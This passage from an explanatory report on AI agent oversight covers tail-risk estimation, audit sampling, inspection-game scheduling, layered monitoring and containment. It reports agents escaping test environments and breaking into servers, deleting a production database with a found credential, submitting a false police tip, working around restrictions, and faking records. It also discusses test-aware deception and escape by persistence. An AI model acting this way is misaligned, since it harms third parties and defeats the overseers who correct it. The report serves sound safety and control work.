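where *C* and β are constants estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen from six to four, and it should shrink by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

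| Number of prompts | Chance for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A company that ran only the small test might never see the behaviour, but the forecast would warn that a large deployment probably would.

In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere when given different instructions. Those forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and its answers may differ from what an agent does in practice.

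Jones and colleagues checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, so the refund company would still need to run about 1.5 million test tasks to forecast what would happen in 1.5 billion. They also assumed that the prompts in real use would be of the same kind as those in the test, so the forecast doesn't account for a configuration error that creates a new situation.

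When a prompt has a very small chance of producing a harmful response, it can take thousands of responses to see one, so estimating that chance for each prompt requires a lot of sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of responses needed by using importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, sampled responses from this unsafe version, and weighted each by how much less likely the original model was to produce it.

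Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is 20% divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 100 harmful ones, whereas 500 from the original would probably contain none. In experiments, Angell and colleagues could estimate chances of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeating the question.

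Their results also show that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For one request, the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings also raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. A rate measured on one set of prompts may therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands for another set that means the same thing.

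Importance sampling requires access to the model's internal workings, which most operators don't have. Angell and colleagues tested it on fairly small models giving single answers, rather than agents carrying out long tasks. The method also depends on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, so it can't measure harm that the judge fails to recognise.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a more ambitious approach that would not need any examples of the catastrophic behaviour. It would describe mathematically how a wide range of inputs affects each layer of the network in turn, then calculate how often the final output would be catastrophic. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

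That example assumes the features are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be 1%, so an accurate estimate requires a good understanding of how they are related. The method also needs a detector that can recognise catastrophic actions, and the Center doesn't yet know how to build a good enough one.

If the method worked, it could help with models that behave well only during tests. The Center argues that even a very careful deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its estimated chance of catastrophe would be higher than an honest model's, though still too low to observe. In the Center's experiments so far, however, the method has not outperformed importance sampling.

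## Dividing a limited audit budget

An operator can audit only a small share of its agents' tasks, so it has to decide which ones to audit and whether an agent must wait for the result before its action takes effect.

Suppose the refund company has the budget to audit 1,000 of its 1,000,000 tasks each year. At an hour each, the audits would take about half of one employee's working year.

### Random and ranked audits

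The company could pick 1,000 tasks at random, which would give each task a 0.1% chance of being audited. If there is only one attempt and it would be catastrophic, random audits are almost useless, because they would miss it 999 times in 1,000.

The company could instead audit the 1,000 tasks that its monitor scores as most suspicious. If the monitor has a 70% chance of ranking a given attempt that high, the auditors are 700 times as likely to examine it, at the same cost.

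Random audits are much better than ranked audits for measuring a rate. If auditors find 10 bad cases in 1,000 random tasks, the best estimate of the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Ranked audits can't produce an estimate like this. If 600 of the 1,000 most suspicious tasks turn out to be bad, the company knows there were at least 600 bad tasks that year, but the other 999,000 could contain none or 50,000. The company also can't safely compare one year's count with the next, because a better monitor would find more bad tasks even if the model behaved as before.

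Ranking also helps less when attempts are common. At a 1% attempt rate, the agents make 10,000 attempts a year, and 1,000 audits can examine at most a tenth of them. The audits would also recover little money. The year's 500 successful attempts cost $100,000 in total, so even a perfect ranking would recover at most $100 per audit. Random audits would find one successful attempt every two years on average, recovering 10 cents per audit. They are worth paying for because the company can use them to check whether its loss is still within budget.

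The timing of an audit matters as much as the choice of task. Suppose auditors recognise 90% of the attempts they examine. If the company holds each highly ranked action until the auditors have checked it, ranked review stops 63% of attempts. If the actions take effect immediately, the auditors find just as many attempts but may stop none of them.

Concentrated failures therefore call for ranked review before the action takes effect. For diffuse failures, the operator can sample afterwards, either at random or with more weight on valuable transactions. Most deployments have failures of both kinds and need to split the budget. The table assumes that an attempt has a 60% chance of ranking in the top 500 and a 67% chance of ranking in the top 800:

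| Ranked audits | Random audits | Chance that ranking selects a one-off attempt | 95% interval if 1% of the random sample is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | none | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 500 | 500 | 60% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 800 | 200 | 67% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 70% | none |

Splitting the budget evenly between the ranked list and a random sample loses fairly little of the benefit of either. Auditing items lower on the list is less useful than auditing the top ones, and halving the random sample widens the confidence interval by only about 40%. A company whose agents have no realistic route to catastrophe could spend nearly the whole budget on random audits, but one whose agents can reach dangerous systems should favor the ranked list.

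Ranked audits also have the monitor's blind spots. The 70% is an average over all attempts, and an attempt that the monitor can't distinguish from ordinary work may have almost no chance of reaching the auditors. A random sample still has a 0.1% chance of including it. That is too low to prevent a single disaster, but if the model does the same thing in 3,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

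### Why most flags are false alarms

In practice, the company can't wait until December to find out which tasks were the year's most suspicious. It has to set a threshold in advance and hold any task that scores above it. The share of held tasks that are real attempts depends on the attempt rate *a*, the monitor's recall *r*, and *f*, the share of honest tasks that it wrongly flags:

**share of flags that are real = *a* × *r* / (*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)**

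Suppose the monitor flags 90% of attempts and only 1% of honest tasks:

| Attempt rate | Real attempts flagged in a year | Honest tasks flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. False alarms dominate the lower rows because the monitor flags 1% of a very large number of honest tasks. Concentrated failures belong in those rows or below them, since the acceptable rate is so low. An operator guarding against catastrophe should therefore expect nearly all its flags to be false, even when the monitor is working properly.

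The company can audit only 1,000 of the 10,000 flagged tasks each year. It could raise the threshold until only about 1,000 tasks a year exceed it, but the monitor would then flag perhaps 70% of attempts instead of 90%, which is the figure used above. Alternatively, it could add a cheaper check between the monitor and the auditors, as Anthropic does. If this check passes on 90% of the real attempts and 5% of the false alarms, the auditors receive 81% of all attempts and about 500 false alarms a year. This catches more attempts than the higher threshold would and leaves about 500 audits for random sampling. The gain depends on the second check using evidence that the monitor did not, such as network records.

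Flags also arrive unevenly. A thousand a year is fewer than three a day, but even if they came at random, there would be more than five on about 22 days of the year. If the auditors can handle only five a day, the company must decide beforehand what happens to the sixth. The agent should wait for review if the action could be catastrophic, but a customer's refund can go through and join the pool for later sampling.

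The auditors' attention may be a bigger problem. With one attempt in a million tasks and the higher threshold, they would read about 1,400 honest tasks for each attempt they read. If boredom lowered the share of those attempts they recognised from 90% to 50%, the review would stop 35% of all attempts rather than 63%. The company can check for this by planting known bad tasks in the queue and counting how many the auditors report.

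### Sampling by value

Financial auditors face a similar choice when a business has far more transactions than they can check. In one method, monetary-unit sampling, they select dollars instead of transactions and examine the transaction each dollar belongs to, so a $1,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be checked as a $10 one.

Suppose a company's agents pay 10,000 supplier invoices a year, worth $20 million, and an auditor can examine 200. The auditor divides $20 million by 200 to get an interval of $100,000, picks a random starting point, selects every 100,000th dollar and examines the invoice containing it. An invoice for $1,000 has a 1% chance of being selected, and one for $100,000 or more is certain to be.

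The method works well against both large and small thefts. Suppose an agent pays $100,000 to a fake supplier, either in one payment or in 100 payments of $1,000:

| | Chance of examining the single $100,000 payment | Chance of examining at least one of the $1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 200 invoices chosen at random | 2% | 87% |
| 200 invoices chosen by value | 100% | 63% |

Random selection is better at catching the small payments, but it would almost certainly miss the large one. An operator that doesn't know whether its losses will come from a few large actions or many small ones has good reason to prefer sampling by value.

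The sample also gives an estimate of the total error in dollars. If a selected $1,000 invoice should have been $600, 40% of it is wrong, and the auditor assumes that 40% of the $100,000 interval it represents is wrong too. That adds $40,000 to the estimate. If none of the 200 invoices contains an error, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the total error of 3/200 of $20 million, or $300,000.

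That upper limit assumes that no invoice can be wrong by more than its recorded amount. This is reasonable for overpayments but not for many agent actions. A change to an access permission has a recorded value of zero, so an auditor who sampled by dollars would never select it, even if it exposed the whole customer database. An AI operator should weight each action by the most harm it could do, which is the quantity ρ from Christiano's analysis. If the operator can't estimate that even roughly, the action belongs with the ranked reviews.

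### What nuclear inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to verify that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors plan for both abrupt diversion, in which a state removes enough material for a weapon in a short time, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up to the same quantity over a long period.

Inspectors have goals for how much diverted material they should be able to detect and how soon. For plutonium the amount is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might require. They aim to detect a diversion within about a month if the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel, and within about three months if it is still inside the fuel, because extracting it takes time. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, they have about a year. The deadline depends on how long the state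 would need to turn the material into a weapon, much as an AI operator's deadline depends on the time left before harm becomes irreversible.

Protracted diversion, in which someone takes nuclear material a little at a time, is hard to detect because the losses can be smaller than the measurement error. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount inspectors want to detect. Diffuse harm from AI can likewise be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, so an operator needs a sample large enough to measure the loss it has budgeted for.

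In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) describes accounting for material as fundamental, with cameras and seals to cover the periods when inspectors are away. A broken seal doesn't necessarily mean that anything is missing, so inspectors measure the material to find out. They can also "freeze" unverified material until someone has measured it. Before some steps that are hard to reverse, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel, an automated system compares the plant operator's declarations with sensor readings and signals when the step may go ahead. This closely resembles holding an AI agent's action for review.

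The IAEA once concentrated on sites that states declared. After finding undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations, it began in the 1990s to look at each state's nuclear activities as a whole. Audits of AI systems can have the same gap, because an operator that samples only logged tasks will learn nothing about an agent whose work is never logged, however good the sampling is.

### Why inspections should be unpredictable

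Inspectors hope that the risk of early detection will deter states from cheating, so the timing of inspections is a strategic problem. Inspection games are mathematical models of this problem, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s and describes later uses in accounting and environmental surveillance.

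The models assume a violator who plans around the inspector. The ideal inspection scheme would persuade such a violator to obey the law (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996, *Inspection games in arms control*). If the violator still breaks the law, the inspector's second aim is to detect the violation with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*).

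Suppose the refund company has the budget to fully audit one day's work each week. If it always audits Fridays, a model that knows the schedule can act on a Monday without being audited. If the company instead gives each day a 20% chance of an audit, the model faces the same risk whichever day it chooses. The company should make a new random draw each morning, so that the model can't use Tuesday's result to predict Wednesday's.

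Unpredictability isn't enough if some targets are more valuable than others. Suppose the company can audit one of two systems each night, an audit catches any attempt on that system, and a missed attempt would cost $3 million on one and $1 million on the other:

| Audit plan | The model's best target | Expected loss from an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Always the $3 million system | The $1 million system | $1 million |
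| Each system half the time, at random | The $3 million system | $1.5 million |
| The $3 million system three nights in four, at random | Either | $750,000 |

Here, choosing which system to audit by coin toss is worse than following a fixed rule. The best plan is to audit the valuable system more often, just enough that the model gains nothing by preferring one system to the other.

Random selection uses no more of the audit budget than a fixed schedule. It guards against models that could plan around a schedule, though current models may not be able to, and against faults that follow a calendar, such as one that appears only when agents process the month-end accounts.

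### How OpenAI divides its attention

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it selects agents' work for review. In March 2026, it described a system that monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and sends suspicious cases to people. The automated review happens within 30 minutes.

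Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is one alert for every 10,000 to 100,000 trajectories, or about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. The attempt rate can't be inferred from these alerts, because many came from staff deliberately testing the system.

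The absence of top-level alerts is weak evidence that catastrophic failures are rare. Even if the monitor missed nothing, 10 million clean trajectories would only put the rate of top-level cases below about 3 in 10 million (by the rule of three), which is 150 times the refund company's limit for a catastrophic failure. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI couldn't yet measure how many cases its monitor missed, so the upper bound could be much higher.

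OpenAI expanded the system after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It described the changes in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* lists four layers, each of which examines fewer cases more closely:

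| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Simple classifiers scan the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a concern |
| 1 | An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence |
| 3 | For sensitive work, an investigator compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence, then decides whether to alert a person |

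Internal coding and the training of the most advanced models skip layer 0 and go to the AI reviewer at layer 1. Elsewhere, OpenAI combines ranked and random selection by sending layer 1 everything that layer 0 flags and a random 5% of the rest.

The random 5% lets auditors estimate how many bad cases layer 0 misses. Suppose layer 0 flags 100 bad cases and the later layers find three more in the random sample. Each of the three represents about 20 in the unflagged work, so layer 0 probably missed about 60 and has a recall of about 63%. With only three cases to go on, the number missed could be from about 12 to 175. The estimate also leaves out bad cases the later layers can't recognise.

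The sample does little to guard against a single catastrophe, because it has only a 5% chance of including a one-off attempt that layer 0 misses. If a model makes 20 attempts that layer 0 misses, the chance of including at least one rises to 64%.

OpenAI also separates its investigators by purpose. Security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to intervene at once, such as an agent that has escaped its test environment. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying, and reviewers compare their reports to find recurring patterns. This division roughly matches the distinction between concentrated and diffuse failures.

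Detection has become faster. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. A real incident in September is better evidence, because the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction of a case it already knew about. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that wasn't authorised to access it. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

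False alarms still limit who gets alerted and when. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, only alerts about the training of the most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Alerts about most other work reach people only during working hours, and alerts about internal coding are switched off. An alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, about twice as long as the warning OpenAI had in the replay. Some critical alerts already pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

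Diario TI also notes that OpenAI gave no figures for how many cases the system detects, so outsiders can judge its latency but not its catch probability. Coverage was another weakness in July, because the incident began in tests where OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

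Outside the company, customers do more of the reviewing themselves. OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases from customers' agents to its own reviewers, though the system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that a flag shows only that an agent's actions need review, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. A business that relies on these flags needs to include time for checking them in its audit budget.

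### Harm that no single task reveals

Both random and ranked audits usually examine one task at a time, so they can miss harm spread across many tasks. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current monitors are particularly likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and coordination visible only across a group of agents. Arora said that roughly 700 agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach and that none looked suspicious individually.

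An operator can audit some groups of related tasks, such as everything that agents did for one customer in a month. This makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise, because tasks in a group tend to resemble each other. If the correlation within groups is 0.3, 100 groups of ten tasks provide as much information about the rate as 270 separate tasks. The loss of precision may be worth accepting when harm builds up in small steps, since an audit of 1,000 unconnected tasks might miss it entirely.

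OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, so the company also has AI agents search for them. These agents change a task or its environment, watch how the model responds and adjust their next try. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These searches don't measure the attempt rate in ordinary work, but they can reveal a dangerous situation before it comes up in real use.

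### The cost of looking back

An operator that audits too little may have to pay for a much larger review later. In autumn 2026, after disclosing that its agents had gained unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases. The Indian Express reports that the review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. One day of that spending would pay for a person to approve every one of the refund company's million refunds for a year.

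Better auditing might not have avoided this expense, since a company that discovers one serious incident will usually want to check for others. The review has also been useful to people outside OpenAI, which has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. But a search of old records can't stop a break-in that has already happened, so for a concentrated failure, the same money would do more good if the operator spent it on review before the agents act.

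## Limiting the damage of a successful attempt

Monitors and audits miss some attempts, so an operator also needs containment, which works even when nobody notices the attempt. Each means of containment mainly lowers one quantity in the formulas:

| Means | Quantity it lowers | Example at the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | *N*, counting only dangerous tasks | Only 1,000 of the 1,000,000 tasks give an agent access to the customer database |
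| Isolation from outside networks | *u*, the success probability | An agent that copies customer records has nowhere to send them |
| Reversible changes and backups | *L*, the loss per success | Staff restore a deleted database for $2,000 |
| Delays and second approvals | *u* | Staff have time to stop a deletion before it becomes permanent |
| Spending limits | ρ, the most one action can cost, and so *L* | The payment software rejects refunds above $200 |
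| Rate limits | *k*, the number of actions before correction | The software processes at most 3,500 refunds a day |

When harm accumulates, halving *N*, *u* or *L* doubles the acceptable attempt rate. When one success would be catastrophic, the acceptable rate is ε / (*N* × *u*), which doesn't depend on *L*, so cutting the loss from $1 billion to $500 million doesn't change it if either loss would bankrupt the company. But if containment makes the loss small enough to absorb, the failure becomes diffuse and the acceptable rate can be much higher.

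### Permissions, networks and limits

Narrow permissions help only if the operator knows what they allow. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* describes how an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent had run into a login problem during routine work and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and its founder, Jer Crane, didn't know it also allowed deletions. An operator can avoid such surprises by checking on a test system what each credential permits.

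Permissions can also last too long. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic described changes that included reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data. If an agent needs a database for 15 minutes a day, a permission that expires afterwards removes the opportunity for harm for 99% of the day. This is less effective against a model that intends harm, because it could act during those 15 minutes.

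Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so if an engineer forgets a setting, the agent is cut off rather than connected. In the security exercises that led to Claude's break-ins, the configuration error left the agent connected. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration. It has since moved its high-risk security tests to stronger isolation, and it wants someone to verify before every test that the environment is sealed.

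Spending limits need to cover the total as well as each payment. Suppose the average honest refund is $40, so the refund company pays out about $110,000 on a normal day. Capping all agents' combined payments at $150,000 a day would bring the daily exposure down from $548,000 and delay honest refunds only on unusually busy days. A cap of $1,000 a day for each of 1,000 agents would be much weaker, because together they could pay out $1 million.

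A rate limit reduces *k* even if nobody responds sooner. If the software can process 27,400 refunds a day, limiting it to 3,500 means agents can misuse 87% fewer refunds before a correction the next day.

### Making a deletion reversible

A single command, reproduced in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, deleted PocketOS's database from the servers of Railway, its hosting provider. The command also erased the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway now delays both kinds of deletion for 48 hours. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that a television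 production lost months of work.

This kind of delay can change how an operator classifies a failure. Suppose each of the refund company's 1,000,000 tasks gives an agent a chance to delete the customer database, 5% of attempts succeed, and losing the database would put the company out of business. The acceptable attempt rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁹, as before, which is one attempt every 500 years.

Now suppose the company holds every deletion for a day, during which staff can undo it at a cost of $2,000 in working time and lost sales. If they always succeeded, the failure would be diffuse and the company could use a loss budget. With a budget of $100,000 a year, the acceptable rate would be 100,000 / (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 2,000), or 0.1%, which is 500,000 times higher than before. The agents could make 1,000 attempts a year, and staff would have to restore the database about once a week.

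In practice, staff will sometimes fail to notice a deletion in time, or find that the stored copy is damaged. If *v* is the share of successful deletions that become permanent, the company has to meet two limits and use the lower one:

**acceptable *a* = the smaller of ε / (*N* × *u* × *v*) and *B* / (*N* × *u* × *L*)**

The table assumes that each safeguard fails 1% of the time, independently of the others:

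| Safeguards | Deletions that become permanent | Acceptable attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | One every 500 years |
| One-day hold | 1 in 100 | One every 5 years |
| Hold and separate backup | 1 in 10,000 | 20 a year |
| Hold, separate backup and a person's approval before final erasure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 a year |

The loss budget sets the limit only in the last row. In the other rows, the small chance of permanent loss still matters more than the cost of restoring the data, so the failure is only partly diffuse. The safeguards also have to be actually separate. A backup on the same volume as the original, as at PocketOS, would be lost with it.

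The company needs fewer safeguards if it stops all its agents at the first attempt it discovers. Undoing a deletion now counts as a discovery. With only the one-day hold, each attempt has a 0.05% chance of causing permanent loss and about a 95% chance of discovery, so the chance of permanent loss before the company stops its agents is about 0.05%, compared with 5.3% without the hold. If there is a 10% chance that the model is disposed to make attempts, the overall risk is about 0.005%, half the company's limit.

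That result depends on *v* being 1%. Staff would notice within minutes if the whole database vanished, but they might not open an old tax file for months. A model that intended harm could target files that staff rarely open, so the company should measure *v* on those as well.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A hold on deletions doesn't protect secrets, because a disclosure can't be undone once an outsider has seen the information. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a fairly harmless case in which a model published research results that staff had told it to share only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several outside researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

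A company can replace a leaked password, though this doesn't recover whatever a thief took in the meantime. But it can't undo the leak of a customer's medical history, the theft of model weights, or a death.

The company can still reduce how much leaks at once. An agent that can open only the record of the customer it is serving can leak one record, while an agent with access to the whole database might leak 2 million. Leaking one record is just as irreversible, but the company can treat such leaks as a diffuse failure if it counts the customers' losses as well as its own. Rate limits can protect very large files, since a terabyte takes 100 days to leave through a connection limited to 10 gigabytes a day, but they can't protect a master password, which fits in one short message.

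The refund company might accept an attempt rate of 0.1% for deletions but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ for copying the whole database to an outsider, even though an agent that can delete records can usually read and copy them too.

### When nobody notices in time

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says that the real-world impact was minimal and that the cases were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

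Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, but Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28, 72 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The company stopped the automated test that had produced the tip only after finding it, and told the police on October 7. The tip did little harm because the police department's filter, rather than a safeguard at Anthropic, had caught it as spam. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The January break-in went unnoticed for even longer, until August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

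A 72-day latency would defeat most of the refund company's containment. The one-day hold would expire 71 days before anyone looked, and every deletion would become permanent. The daily cap of $150,000 would allow losses of up to $10.8 million, more than twice the company's $5 million reserve.

The company could lengthen the hold to match how long staff take to notice wrongful deletions. If they notice 99% within a day and 99.99% within a month, extending the hold from a day to a month raises the acceptable number of attempts from one every five years to 20 a year. A longer hold uses more storage and keeps data that some customers have asked the company to erase. Alternatively, the hold could last until a person confirms the deletion. This protects the data however long the delay, provided that the person checks the deletion before confirming it.

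Anthropic's main response to the October cases was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it had previously done only for some high-risk and cybersecurity ones. Search Engine Journal reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. This measure also works however long detection takes, because an agent with no connection can't submit a form to a real website.

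Anthropic also introduced automatic blocks, which stopped all the reported cases in its tests. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about cases that nobody has found yet. Rules can easily miss something. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions barred the model from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would have ruled out any action the operators forgot to consider.

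### A model that keeps trying

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported a different problem with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had taken unwanted actions during limited, monitored use inside the company. OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't revealed this behaviour. Earlier models usually gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access to the model.

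Many existing safeguards checked one action at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole history of a task. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This raises the catch probability and, because the agent is stopped during the review, also reduces *k*. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

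Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged that all the missed actions were low severity.

The replay is useful evidence, but it has several weaknesses. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or the share that the safeguards caught. Even if there had been 30 independent cases and no serious misses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious misses would be about 10%, by the rule of three. The model also may not have repeated its earlier actions, because its behaviour varies from run to run and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly. A safeguard might have seemed to work when the model had just behaved better. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards after seeing these failures, so the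 replay couldn't show how well they would handle new ones.

Some cases may also have been labeled "low severity" partly because of luck. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. An operator estimating *L* should consider what such an action would have done if it had worked.

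OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. But safeguards protect only the work they cover. According to the date given in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident the day after it published this account. That incident had begun in tests without such monitoring.

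### The cost in speed and usefulness

Containment can disrupt the work of developers and users. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had paused work on most new features. OpenAI made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

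Restricting only the dangerous steps costs the operator much less. If 1,000 of the refund company's tasks each year could do irreversible harm and a second person spends five minutes approving each, the approvals take 83 hours and cost $2,500 at $30 an hour, compared with $500,000 for approving every refund.

Badly designed containment can also increase the attempt rate. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish a task they can't complete as given, and many of the cases in its October report began with unclear or impossible tasks. Suppose the refund company blocks a website that its agents need. If this halves each attempt's chance of success but triples the attempt rate, the number of successful attempts rises by half. The company should check that agents can still do their work within the new limits, and give them an easy way to stop and report when they can't.

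### Whether the limits will hold for stronger models

A more serious objection is that containment may work on today's models and fail on their successors. OpenAI's earlier models failed to find a weakness in one isolated environment, but the long-running model found one in about an hour. A test with the earlier models would have put the probability of a successful escape near zero, even though a later model could escape.

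Persistence alone can make a model much more likely to get out. If each try has an independent 1% chance of finding a weakness, a model that gives up after ten tries has about a 10% chance of getting out, while an equally skilful model that makes 500 tries has about a 99% chance.

Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its environment and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. This is better evidence than a test with an older model, but it wouldn't expose a model that found a way out and didn't reveal it.

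The objection is weaker for limits that don't depend on keeping the agent inside a piece of software. An agent can't erase a backup on a disconnected disk without help from a person. It also can't easily exceed a spending limit that a bank enforces on its own systems, though a very capable model might try to break into those systems or deceive the bank's staff.

An operator can allow for a stronger model by assuming that isolation will fail completely. For the refund company, this raises *u* for a leak from 5% to 100% and cuts the acceptable attempt rate by a factor of 20, to one attempt every 10,000 years. No test could show that a model meets that rate, so the company should install the new model without access to the full database.

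## Responding to a caught attempt

An operator that catches an attempt can continue as before, restrict what its agents may do, retrain the model or withdraw it.

| Response | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Staff block or undo this one attempt | Every copy of the model still has the same tendency |
| Restrict | All copies lose a permission or have to wait for approval | Agents may find another route |
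| Retrain | The developer changes the model's behaviour | The remaining attempts may be the ones the monitor misses |
| Withdraw | No copy of the model runs | The replacement may behave the same way |

Restricting the model's permissions is usually a sensible first step, because an operator can remove a permission from every copy within minutes and restore it later. This gives staff time to find out what happened. An operator that can't retrain the model must eventually keep the restrictions, lift them or switch to another model.

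### How much one catch reveals

Suppose the refund company is 99% sure that its model is safe, meaning that it attempts serious harm only once in 10 million tasks. The company sees a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it makes an attempt once in 1,000 tasks. The company then checks 10,000 tasks, less than four days' work for its agents, and finds at least one attempt.

A dangerous model would almost certainly make an attempt in 10,000 tasks, while a safe one would have only a 0.1% chance of doing so. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the company's starting estimate:

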